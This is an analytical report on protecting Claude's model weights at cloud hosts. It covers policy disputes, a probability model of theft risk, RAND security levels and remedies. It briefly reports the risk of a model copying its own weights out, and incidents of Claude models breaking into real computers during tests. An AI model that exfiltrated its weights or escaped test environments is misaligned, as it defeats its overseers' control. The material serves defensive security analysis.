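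Habryka probably understated the technical difficulty. On a machine that Anthropic rents, the host's team would need physical access and would also have to defeat Anthropic's encryption and software, most likely by altering firmware ahead of time. Habryka's premise is stronger for Bedrock, where AWS writes and runs the software that loads the weights. Habryka also took Anthropic's work with Pattern Labs on confidential computing as a sign that its hosts didn't yet follow the recommendations. The lack of on-chip protection on Trainium and TPUs partly supports that inference.

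### Anthropic's two answers

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post. He wrote that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, that "cloud environments are no different", and that it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He declined to discuss specific partners.

Habryka took this to mean that no cloud company could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to, and asked Clinton to confirm it. According to Habryka's summary, Clinton replied instead that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern. Under that exclusion, Anthropic can have every ASL-3 control in place on a partner's machines and still have made no promise about theft by the partner's leaders.

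Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of the May exclusion, and that this was separate from what Clinton had said about security at cloud partners. Together, the replies amount to a promise that covers outsiders who attack a host but not the people who run it.

Clinton also wrote that Anthropic would "eventually" treat some deployments differently for models that needed ASL-4 protection or higher. Anthropic could do that by keeping its strongest models off certain hosts. It hasn't applied such a restriction to cloud companies in general, since Amazon and Google both run Fable models on their own platforms.

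### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's defense works only if people at a host can be "insiders" under the policy. Habryka thought the word plainly meant people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky read it as anyone with authorized access, and said the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's definition of insider threats was closer to his reading.

The wording of version 2.2 mostly favors Habryka. The footnote defining insiders is attached to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers, and Anthropic justified excluding insiders by citing the small number of employees who could steal a model. But the definition gives Karnofsky some support, because it depends on access to "systems that process model weights," which a cloud company's administrator has, rather than on who employs the person.

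The number of people involved depends on the definition. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition covered about 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas Habryka and others who had read the policy expected 50 to 100. Both figures are rough guesses. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access to the weights, and he expected fewer insiders outside Anthropic than within it.

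He then explained that by sophisticated insiders he had meant people with permission to access the weights, and that he wasn't sure why the policy referred to "systems" instead. This narrower definition makes the group smaller, but it undermines the defense, because the exclusion no longer covers a technician or executive who can reach a machine but doesn't have permission to see the weights. Habryka pointed this out, and Karnofsky guessed that such people would find it quite hard to steal the weights, though he wasn't confident.

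| Meaning of "insider" | How many people | Does the exclusion cover theft by a host's staff? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own people with access | 50–100 (Habryka) | No |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | 2,000–3,000 (Habryka) | Yes, for staff with that access |
| Anyone with permission to access the weights | More inside Anthropic than outside (Karnofsky) | Only for the few with permission |

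These estimates date from November 2025. Since then, Azure, SpaceX and several smaller companies have begun hosting Claude or agreed to supply machines for it, so the broadest group has almost certainly grown.

Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge would accept his reading, which seems about right for the meaning of "insider". It is harder to tell whether Anthropic broke the policy, because the policy required protection against "most" attackers and the controls at each host are secret. Anthropic had also reserved the right to let its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, settle unintended ambiguities. It promised to try to clarify such ambiguities in the next update, and Karnofsky told Habryka he would push for that.

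### Whether a host would try

Habryka estimated about a 50% chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The 6% figure covers the weights of any competitor, so the chance of an attempt on Claude in particular is lower. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, a very big event but not an unprecedented one.

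Karnofsky doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and thought their executives were unlikely to approve the idea. Each company would be risking its contracts and Anthropic shares, which supports his view. The year that Habryka's forecast covered has ended without any public report of an attempt. That is weak evidence, since an event with a 6% chance usually doesn't happen and a successful theft might stay secret.

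Karnofsky's one exception was that executives might see things differently once AI was far more capable than it was in late 2025. A year later, Claude is much more capable, and both the rewards of stealing it and the contracts that discourage theft have grown.

Habryka also worried about Microsoft. He believed its data centers were generally known to be much less secure than Amazon's or Google's, and guessed that many attackers without a government's resources could get at Claude's weights there. He gave no evidence beyond this reputation and the similar concern of Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, and wrote that he was "really not confident". If he was right, this would have been a clearer breach of the policy than anything involving executives, because the policy covered criminal hackers however "insider" was defined. Anthropic had removed the list of attackers by the time Azure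 began hosting Claude for Foundry's customers.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The company's main argument was that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones might set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

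In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. The policy no longer has a list of attackers, a definition of insiders or a clause on third-party environments. Anthropic therefore deleted the wording it had disputed with Habryka without ever clarifying it.

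Copies at partners probably keep some protection. If ASL-3 controls covered every cloud deployment in 2025, as Clinton wrote, weakening them at one host would conflict with the promise to maintain them. But outsiders can no longer compare Anthropic's protection with a published list of attackers. The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but the policy has no clause on hosts, so the officer has less to check those contracts against.

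Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For AI that could replace scarce weapons experts, or that greatly speeds up AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4, the second highest of RAND's five levels, which is meant to resist most operations by the most capable states. At the research threshold, it also recommends that even malicious employees and contractors with the highest access, up to the chief executive, gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. That would reverse the exclusion of May 2025. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

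In the same passage, Anthropic writes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which host Claude, also develop AI models. Under such a regime, Anthropic could therefore meet its own recommendation while trusting the companies that worried Habryka.

Anthropic also promises to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could match it at similar cost. This could improve protection at hosts. For example, if Google began using its confidential TPUs to hide Gemini's weights from its own staff, Anthropic would have to try to do the same for Claude, provided it could rent those chips on comparable terms.

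### Security goals in the Roadmap

Anthropic now states its plans to improve security in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which the policy requires. The policy describes the plans as public goals rather than hard commitments. In the October 19, 2026 version, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It withholds some details to avoid helping attackers.

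In October, Anthropic added the physical security of data centers and "platform security" to this goal, citing the growth of its own data centers and of its "bare-metal deployments" on whole rented servers. Of its current goals, this one applies most directly to the machines in partners' buildings. Platform security presumably includes firmware and other low-level software, which Anthropic has to manage itself on bare metal. The new areas are relevant to the sites it leases and possibly to SpaceX's, but they have no obvious effect on Bedrock or Google's platform, where the cloud company runs the model.

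Anthropic still seems to be adding these protections as it moves into its leased facilities, since at least one of them opened this year and the deadline is more than six months away. It may already meet a lower standard at the sites that are open, but it hasn't described one.

Anthropic also set itself experimental security projects, recorded in its *Previous goals*. In February, the candidates included a study of whether confidential computing could protect a model throughout its development. The study would have addressed a gap in the Pattern Labs design, which covers only finished models, but Anthropic chose two other projects in April.

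In one of them, Anthropic built a small prototype of its main research systems under extreme security, including isolated networks. It wrote in May that it was skeptical such networks were feasible within one to two years, and it moved staff to its main security goal. By October it had tested how much the restrictions would slow its work and had begun using some of the controls. It had given physical security less attention. Anthropic also planned to run some serving systems in isolated environments "in the near future", but did not name a host or a site.

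The other project, inference verification, checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that someone at a host had altered Claude or swapped in another model, but not that someone had copied the weights, because copying them doesn't change Claude's answers. Anthropic has a prototype running on its live service, and the message signing it introduced as part of this work has caught one harmless fault.

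Anthropic also aims, by January 1, 2027, to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by insiders, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". On a rented machine, Anthropic can record what its own staff and software do. Records of what the host's administrators do beneath that software belong to the host, so Anthropic would need a contract to get them and a way to check them.

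### What the risk reports add

Since February, Anthropic has also had to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, it must either keep its safeguards in line with these reports or disclose noteworthy changes. The reports therefore partly replace the ASL-3 attacker list. If Anthropic significantly weakened the protection it had described for copies at a host, it should disclose that in the next report.

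Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections and devotes an appendix to them. It also shows that Clinton's assurance has a limit, because Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2 protections, which are meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than its newer models. Sonnet 4 was the first Claude model that AWS offered with global routing, so some of the most widely available copies never had to meet ASL-3.

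Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security in its chapter on misalignment, among measures that can block a model from taking harmful actions. An earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 also discusses weight security and misalignment together. In this context, the theft Anthropic has in mind is Claude copying its own weights to an outside machine. Limits on outgoing traffic help prevent this because Claude, unlike a company hosting the weights, has to work through Anthropic's software.

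The public versions of the reports are a poor source of details about hosts. Anthropic may redact information because of its contracts with other companies, and the policy gives "organizations with whom we work" as an example of what is withheld. Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, some of whom could notice errors in a description of a partner's security.

Outside readers have mostly focused on other subjects. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August report for sharing information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose, some of it "rather alarming". His fairly positive view assumed that Anthropic wasn't leaving out the worst. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* focused on a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026, when a large set of contractors' conversations bypassed the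 filters against biological weapons.

That lapse did not involve stolen weights, but it affects how far to trust a statement that a protection applies everywhere. Anthropic had described the filters as part of ASL-3, but for eleven months they weren't running on part of its own traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computers during tests, after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave them internet access. If errors like these can go unnoticed, Clinton's assurance about every cloud deployment needs checking at each host.

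The policy provides for two kinds of outside review. A reviewer must examine the full report whenever it covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters to the overall risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings. Each year another outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the protections work. Neither review requires anyone to visit a partner's data center. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. They have employee-like access to Anthropic, but it doesn't let them inspect Amazon's or Google's systems.

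| Document | Promise about weights | What it states about partners' machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSP 2.1 (March 2025) | Protection against listed attackers and most insiders | The same criteria apply |
| RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | The same, without insiders who have access | The same criteria apply |
| RSP 3.4 (July 2026) | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | No separate rule; an officer reviews major contracts |
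| Roadmap (October 2026) | Most of a list of improvements by July 2027 | Goals for leased data centers and bare-metal servers |

### The research threshold and the delayed training run

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amended prospectus, in which Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold by itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

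Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have had direct consequences for every host. Version 2.2 set its highest research threshold at two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic estimated the normal pace at 35-fold a year in effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better methods:

35 × 35 = 1,225, or roughly 1,000-fold in a year

An observed or projected increase of that size required at least the ASL-4 Security Standard, which was meant to stop theft by states. Copies in partners' data centers would presumably have needed it too. Anthropic measures the current threshold somewhat differently, so an increase that crosses one threshold wouldn't necessarily cross the other. The old policy also let Anthropic lower its requirements if a competitor had passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

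Under version 3.4, security at about the level of SL4 is only a recommendation at this threshold. Anthropic's own plan is to run experimental security projects, keep better records, do more testing and get outside review of its risk reports. It had expected to complete most of its Roadmap goals by the time AI could automate research, which it thought might happen as early as the start of 2027. Instead it declared the threshold crossed almost eight months before its main security goal is due.

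In its next Risk Report, due by mid-February, Anthropic has to discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether its protections meet the standards it recommends for those thresholds. It may also have to submit the report to an outside reviewer, but that rule applies to models past the threshold, and Anthropic based its finding on models it hasn't finished.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than Anthropic had at the time, and that the company wanted to improve "the security guarding its model weights".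 Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

The delay is stronger evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a Roadmap goal, because the company lost time to close competitors. The delay also means Anthropic judged its security in November inadequate for the model it was about to train. The announcement doesn't identify the weak points. Anthropic trains on rented hardware, so the new model's checkpoints will almost certainly be on a partner's machines from the first days of training, and at least some of the improvements should be needed there. Training is due to start about six months before the deadline for the Roadmap's improvements, and Anthropic hasn't published which of them it will require by January.

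## How the number of hosts changes the risk of theft

Anthropic will have to apply its next security improvements at more companies than hosted Claude a year ago. Each of those companies gives a thief another way to reach the weights. But "more hosts" can mean more organizations, sites, copies or people, and these don't all raise the risk equally.

### Counting organizations

The table below collects the roles described in the partner sections. "Stated" means Anthropic or the partner has disclosed the role, "reported" means a news outlet or analyst has described it, and "inferred" means it follows from other evidence. A dash means no known role.

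| Organization | Copy on its site or hardware now | Owns the building | Owns the chips | Runs the system software | Holds the keys | Runs the model service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | Stated | Inferred | Stated | Stated | Inferred, for Bedrock | Stated, for Bedrock |
| Google | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred, for its own platform | Stated, for its own platform |
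| Microsoft | Stated | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | — |
| SpaceX | Reported | Inferred | Reported | Inferred | Unknown | — |
| Fluidstack | Inferred | — | — | Unknown | — | — |
| TeraWulf | Inferred | Stated | — | — | — | — |
| Broadcom and the special-purpose company | Inferred | — | Reported | — | — | — |
| Nscale, Lambda, CoreWeave and Volta | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred | Inferred | Unknown | — |
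| Anthropic | Stated | — | — | Inferred, at leased sites | Inferred, at leased sites | Stated, elsewhere |

The organizations that run the system software matter most. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX very probably all run it on machines that hold Claude today. In November 2025, the public evidence pointed only to Amazon and Google. If the four smaller cloud companies also receive copies, the number of these organizations will reach eight, or nine if Fluidstack administers servers.

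The table leaves out the hosts' own contractors, such as heating and ventilation companies. Every data center has contractors like these, and they can also give an attacker a way in. RAND (2024) cites the breach of the retailer Target, in which the attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and then used its access to Target's network.

### Counting sites, copies and people

A second site under the same company gives an intruder another building to break into and more technicians to bribe. It usually doesn't add a separate set of administrator accounts or security policies, so it raises the risk of physical theft more than the risk of remote theft.

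Extra working copies add even less. The illustrative 2-terabyte model needs at least 21 chips with 96 gigabytes of memory each, which is about what a Trainium2 has:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 96 gigabytes per chip = 20.8, so 21 chips

500,000 chips ÷ 21 chips per copy = about 23,800 copies

A real cluster of that size would hold fewer copies, because the chips also need memory for users' conversations. At one copy per 64-chip UltraServer, it would hold 7,800, the figure given earlier for Rainier. In either case one company runs every machine, so adding the first copy at a new company changes the risk far more than adding the ten-thousandth at Amazon.

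Unmonitored copies are an exception. RAND lists less secure extra copies among 38 ways to steal weights, and gives leftover training checkpoints and a researcher's temporary copy as examples. In one of the real cases it cites, attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment outside the live service.

A thief may not need a complete copy either. RAND advises security teams to assume that a thief would keep only 4 bits of each weight, which would shrink the 2-terabyte file to 500 gigabytes. Because part of a model might be dangerous by itself, RAND also recommends treating the effective size as a tenth of the real size or less. At a tenth of the size, a limit of 10 megabytes a second would delay a thief by about five and a half hours, compared with 2.3 days for the full file.

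The number of people with access is the hardest to establish, as the dispute over who counts as an insider showed. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access had a 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The yearly risk would be 0.05% with 50 people and about 3% with 3,000. A host that gives many employees access could therefore be riskier than several hosts that each give it to only a few.

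### A simple model of the total risk

Suppose that each host has some yearly probability *p* of losing the weights to a thief. Let *c* be the yearly probability of a theft from a cause common to all hosts, such as a dishonest Anthropic employee. The weights stay safe for the year only if none of these thefts happens, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The inputs in the next table are invented because nobody has published measured values. The table shows how the formula behaves, but it can't be used to estimate how likely Claude's weights are to be stolen.

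| Hosts | Common risk | Risk at each host | Total yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 2.97% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 5.85% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% at four, 5% at one | 9.66% |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 9.66% |

When the probabilities are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so going from two hosts to five nearly doubles the risk in this example. Raising one host's risk from 1% to 5% increases the total about as much as adding four more hosts at 1%. A 5% risk shared by all hosts has exactly the same effect, and Anthropic couldn't reduce it by dropping hosts.

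The risk also accumulates over time, because nobody can take back stolen weights. Five hosts at 1% would have a total risk of 16.5% over three years. RAND similarly notes that its estimates give the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the chance of at least one success is higher if many groups try.

The formula has no term for how much work each host does. A host that answers 2% of Claude's requests has the same weights as one that answers half of them. Anthropic wouldn't make the weights much safer by moving most of its work from a host with weak security to one with strong security, unless it also deleted every copy at the weaker host. A host's size has some indirect effect on the risk, since a bigger fleet needs more staff and is more likely to hold checkpoints.

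The calculation also has to be done separately for each model, because a company that serves only an old Claude model adds nothing to the risk that someone steals the newest one.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if a theft at one host is equally likely whether or not there is a theft at another. There are several reasons to doubt that it is.

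One is shared software. Someone who took control of Anthropic's orchestration layer might be able to reach copies at every host, so the chance of that belongs in *c*. A flaw in Nvidia's driver is harder to place, because it would affect Microsoft and SpaceX but not the Trainium and TPU machines. Including it in both Microsoft's and SpaceX's probabilities would count the same flaw twice and make the total too high.

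Attackers also choose their targets. If there were only one attacker, with time for one attempt a year, it would probably pick the weakest host. The total risk would then depend on how secure that host was, rather than on the number of hosts. It would be 1.99% with either two or five hosts at 1%, and adding one host at 5% would raise it to 5.95%. The formula fits better when there are many attackers or one attacker can try every host.

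Defenders have limited time too. With each new host, Anthropic has another contract to negotiate, more firmware to check and more technicians to vet. If looking after five hosts instead of two raised the risk at each from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk would be 8.2% instead of 5.85%. But Anthropic could use what it learned from a failed attack at one host to protect the others.

### RAND's security levels and the case for few copies

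RAND's 2024 report is the most detailed public guide to protecting model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including AI company staff and government security specialists, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks for that limits copies or hosts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Weights mainly in standard cloud data centers |
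| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A limited number of monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few centrally managed locations; no access for third-party services |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage; confidential computing where available |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for copies in production |

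The advice to centralize copies first appears at SL2. RAND calls it a prerequisite for many other controls, because a security team can't restrict or monitor a copy it doesn't know about.

At SL3, a developer may keep separate copies for training, research and serving users, but employees can't make more on their own. Setting up a copy in a new data center requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and no more than 20 people should be able to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorized access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

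None of this requires a developer to use a single company. Anthropic could keep copies at both Amazon and Google and still manage them centrally. But RAND's SL3 benchmark also calls for no third-party service to have access to the weights, which is very hard to reconcile with Bedrock or Google's platform, where the cloud company runs the model. It also calls for the developer or a specialist security firm to handle physical security rather than the building's owner, whereas Anthropic's largest hosts use their own guards.

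These conflicts show that the way Anthropic sells Claude goes against expert advice from 2024 even on stopping criminals and insiders, who are easier to stop than states. They don't mean that Anthropic has broken a promise, because RAND offers its benchmarks as guidance, not as a standard, and Anthropic's ASL-3 belongs to a different scale despite the similar name.

OpenAI once described a tighter arrangement, saying in October 2023 that it didn't distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models to anyone but Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

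RAND has not withdrawn its advice since 2024. In a later report, it extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the methods a company uses to build its models, and finds them harder to protect than weights because knowledge of them is spread among many people. Working with several chip designers therefore adds another risk, since their engineers may learn something about Claude's architecture even if they never see the weights.

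### What Anthropic gains from several hosts

The best argument for spreading Claude across hosts is that Anthropic can lose one and keep operating. Although breaching one host is enough for a theft, a total outage requires all of them to go down at once. If each host had a 1% chance of being down on a given day (again an invented figure), two independent hosts would both be down on 0.01% of days. The shared orchestration layer reduces this benefit, since a fault in it could stop work everywhere. Anthropic is also short of capacity, so losing even one large host would hurt its service.

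This resilience can also help security. If Anthropic suspected that someone had broken into a host, it could withdraw the keys, shut down Claude there and move its most important customers elsewhere. With a single host, it would have to choose between taking Claude offline and leaving the weights exposed while it investigated.

Having several suppliers also gives Anthropic more bargaining power. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes argues that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company because it deliberately diversified its computing. Rolfes adds that contracted capacity is different from capacity that has power and permits. Anthropic could demand better protection, for example by giving its next contract to whichever host accepts independent firmware checks, but no published source shows that it has done this. Its leverage over the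 three big clouds is weakened by the minimum payments it owes them "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus as quoted by Zinner.

The prospectus gives another reason to spread work across several hosts, which is to depend less on any one rival. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business, and spreading the work reduces what each of them can see. Amazon can measure the demand for Claude on its own machines, but not how much Anthropic runs at Google.

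Spreading Claude across more hosts means each host sees less of Anthropic's usage data, but it also exposes the weights more, because every host that runs the newest model has a complete copy. An arrangement that protects Anthropic's business plans from its rivals can therefore put its weights within reach of more of those rivals. Anthropic Direct avoids this conflict if Anthropic runs the servers.

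Most of these benefits come with the second and third hosts. A sixth adds little resilience or bargaining power, but it raises the risk of theft by about as much as each earlier host did. The most likely reason Anthropic uses more than three is that no two or three companies could supply enough chips quickly enough.

### What the December 2026 cyber test changes

All of these probabilities depend partly on the cost of an attack, which is falling quickly. On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes how two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help. The institute built the network, named Zero Energy, to have strong security controls and no deliberate way in.

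Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools.

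| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

In April, the best result on the AI Security Institute's earlier network was much weaker. The institute found that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on this small, poorly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours for the same attack.

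At $168 a run, an attacker could try five similar networks for $840. That undermines the assumption that attackers have time for only one target. If trying every host is cheap, the formula that combines all the hosts' risks becomes more realistic, and each additional host adds more to the risk of theft.

Cheaper attacks could also raise the risk at each host. If every probability in the earlier example doubled to 2%, the total risk with two hosts would be 5.88%, almost the same as with five hosts at 1%. Cutting the number of hosts from five to two would then only offset the increase.

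The test doesn't show that a model could take Claude's weights from Amazon or Google for a few hundred dollars. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also turned off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. A thief who stole such a model's weights could run it without those safeguards, so one theft could make the next easier.

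The security firm Irregular, which worked with Anthropic on confidential inference, found a limit to these abilities in tests on real software and hardware. According to its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any of the "Elite" ones. The results don't cover the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra.

Amazon and Google are much better defended than a typical company, so cheap AI attacks probably raise the risk most at newer hosts. Those hosts can use the same models to find their own security flaws first, but they then have to fix them quickly. AI hacking is much less useful to a thief who has to get past a guard or bribe a technician.

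The test also weakens the link between RAND's levels and particular kinds of attacker. RAND based the levels on what each kind of attacker could do in 2024 and warned that those abilities might change. A criminal gang with a model that does original security research may now have some of the abilities RAND attributed to states, so a host that could stop criminals in 2024 may no longer be able to.

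### Which remedies help most

The next table uses the simple model to make a rough comparison of remedies. It starts from the example with one weak host and uses the same invented inputs.

| Change | Total yearly risk |
| --- | --- |
| None: four hosts at 1%, one at 5%, common risk of 1% | 9.66% |
| Halve the common risk | 9.20% |
| Drop one of the hosts at 1% | 8.74% |
| Improve the weak host to 1% | 5.85% |
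| Drop the weak host | 4.90% |
| Keep the newest model at only two hosts, both at 1% | 2.97% |

Improving security at a weak host removes most of the theft risk that dropping the host would, and Anthropic keeps the capacity. Dropping a host with strong security reduces the risk only a little. Anthropic should therefore worry more about which hosts have its newest model than about how many hosts it uses.

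Anthropic has an unusually good chance now to limit its next model to fewer hosts, because it has postponed training that model until January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the prospectus describes a delay of more than a month, probably the same one, and attributes it to protection against weight theft. Until training starts there are no checkpoints, so Anthropic can limit the hosts before making the first copy. It would also have to generate its rollouts at those hosts and give up some of the flexibility of its orchestration layer.

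The limit would be harder to keep after release, because Amazon and Google need the weights to run a model on their own platforms. They could instead sell access to copies that Anthropic runs elsewhere, as Microsoft does with the Fable models. Anthropic might lose sales, because some customers would object to their data leaving the cloud they had chosen. That loss seems acceptable for the most dangerous models, at least in the first months.

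**Serving-only sites.** As a modest version of this remedy, Anthropic could keep checkpoints and unreleased models out of data centers that serve the public. An intruder there could then steal only models that customers could already use. Anthropic would have to stop using the same chips for training and serving, a practice it followed at Rainier in 2025, and would get less use out of expensive hardware.

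RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a much stricter version, with buildings designed only to run finished models and protect them at SL5. Inside, engineers would divide the system into separate parts, connect them through data diodes (devices that let data pass in only one direction) and mathematically verify the rules for exchanging data. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve, but it now says developers can build such a site with proven technology.

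The restrictions would make these sites a poor fit for most of Claude's work. RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access rule out general use, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Anthropic releases new models often and keeps tuning its serving software, and fixed software would prevent these updates. A small site of this kind could still suit Mythos, whose customers need approval anyway. But it would protect Mythos only if Anthropic also removed the model, and any Fable model with the same weights, from its less secure hosts.

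**Removing old copies** is the cheapest remedy, but it does the least to protect the newest model. Google's platform alone lists 21 Claude models, and a thief would gain less from the older ones. It makes sense to start with forgotten copies of recent models, including checkpoints from finished training runs, backups, and files engineers left behind after converting a model for new chips.

RAND recommends searching the network regularly for such copies, though on Bedrock only AWS can do this. Deleting a model's serving copies at a host eliminates the risk of the model being stolen from that host only if no backup or discarded drive still holds the weights in usable form.
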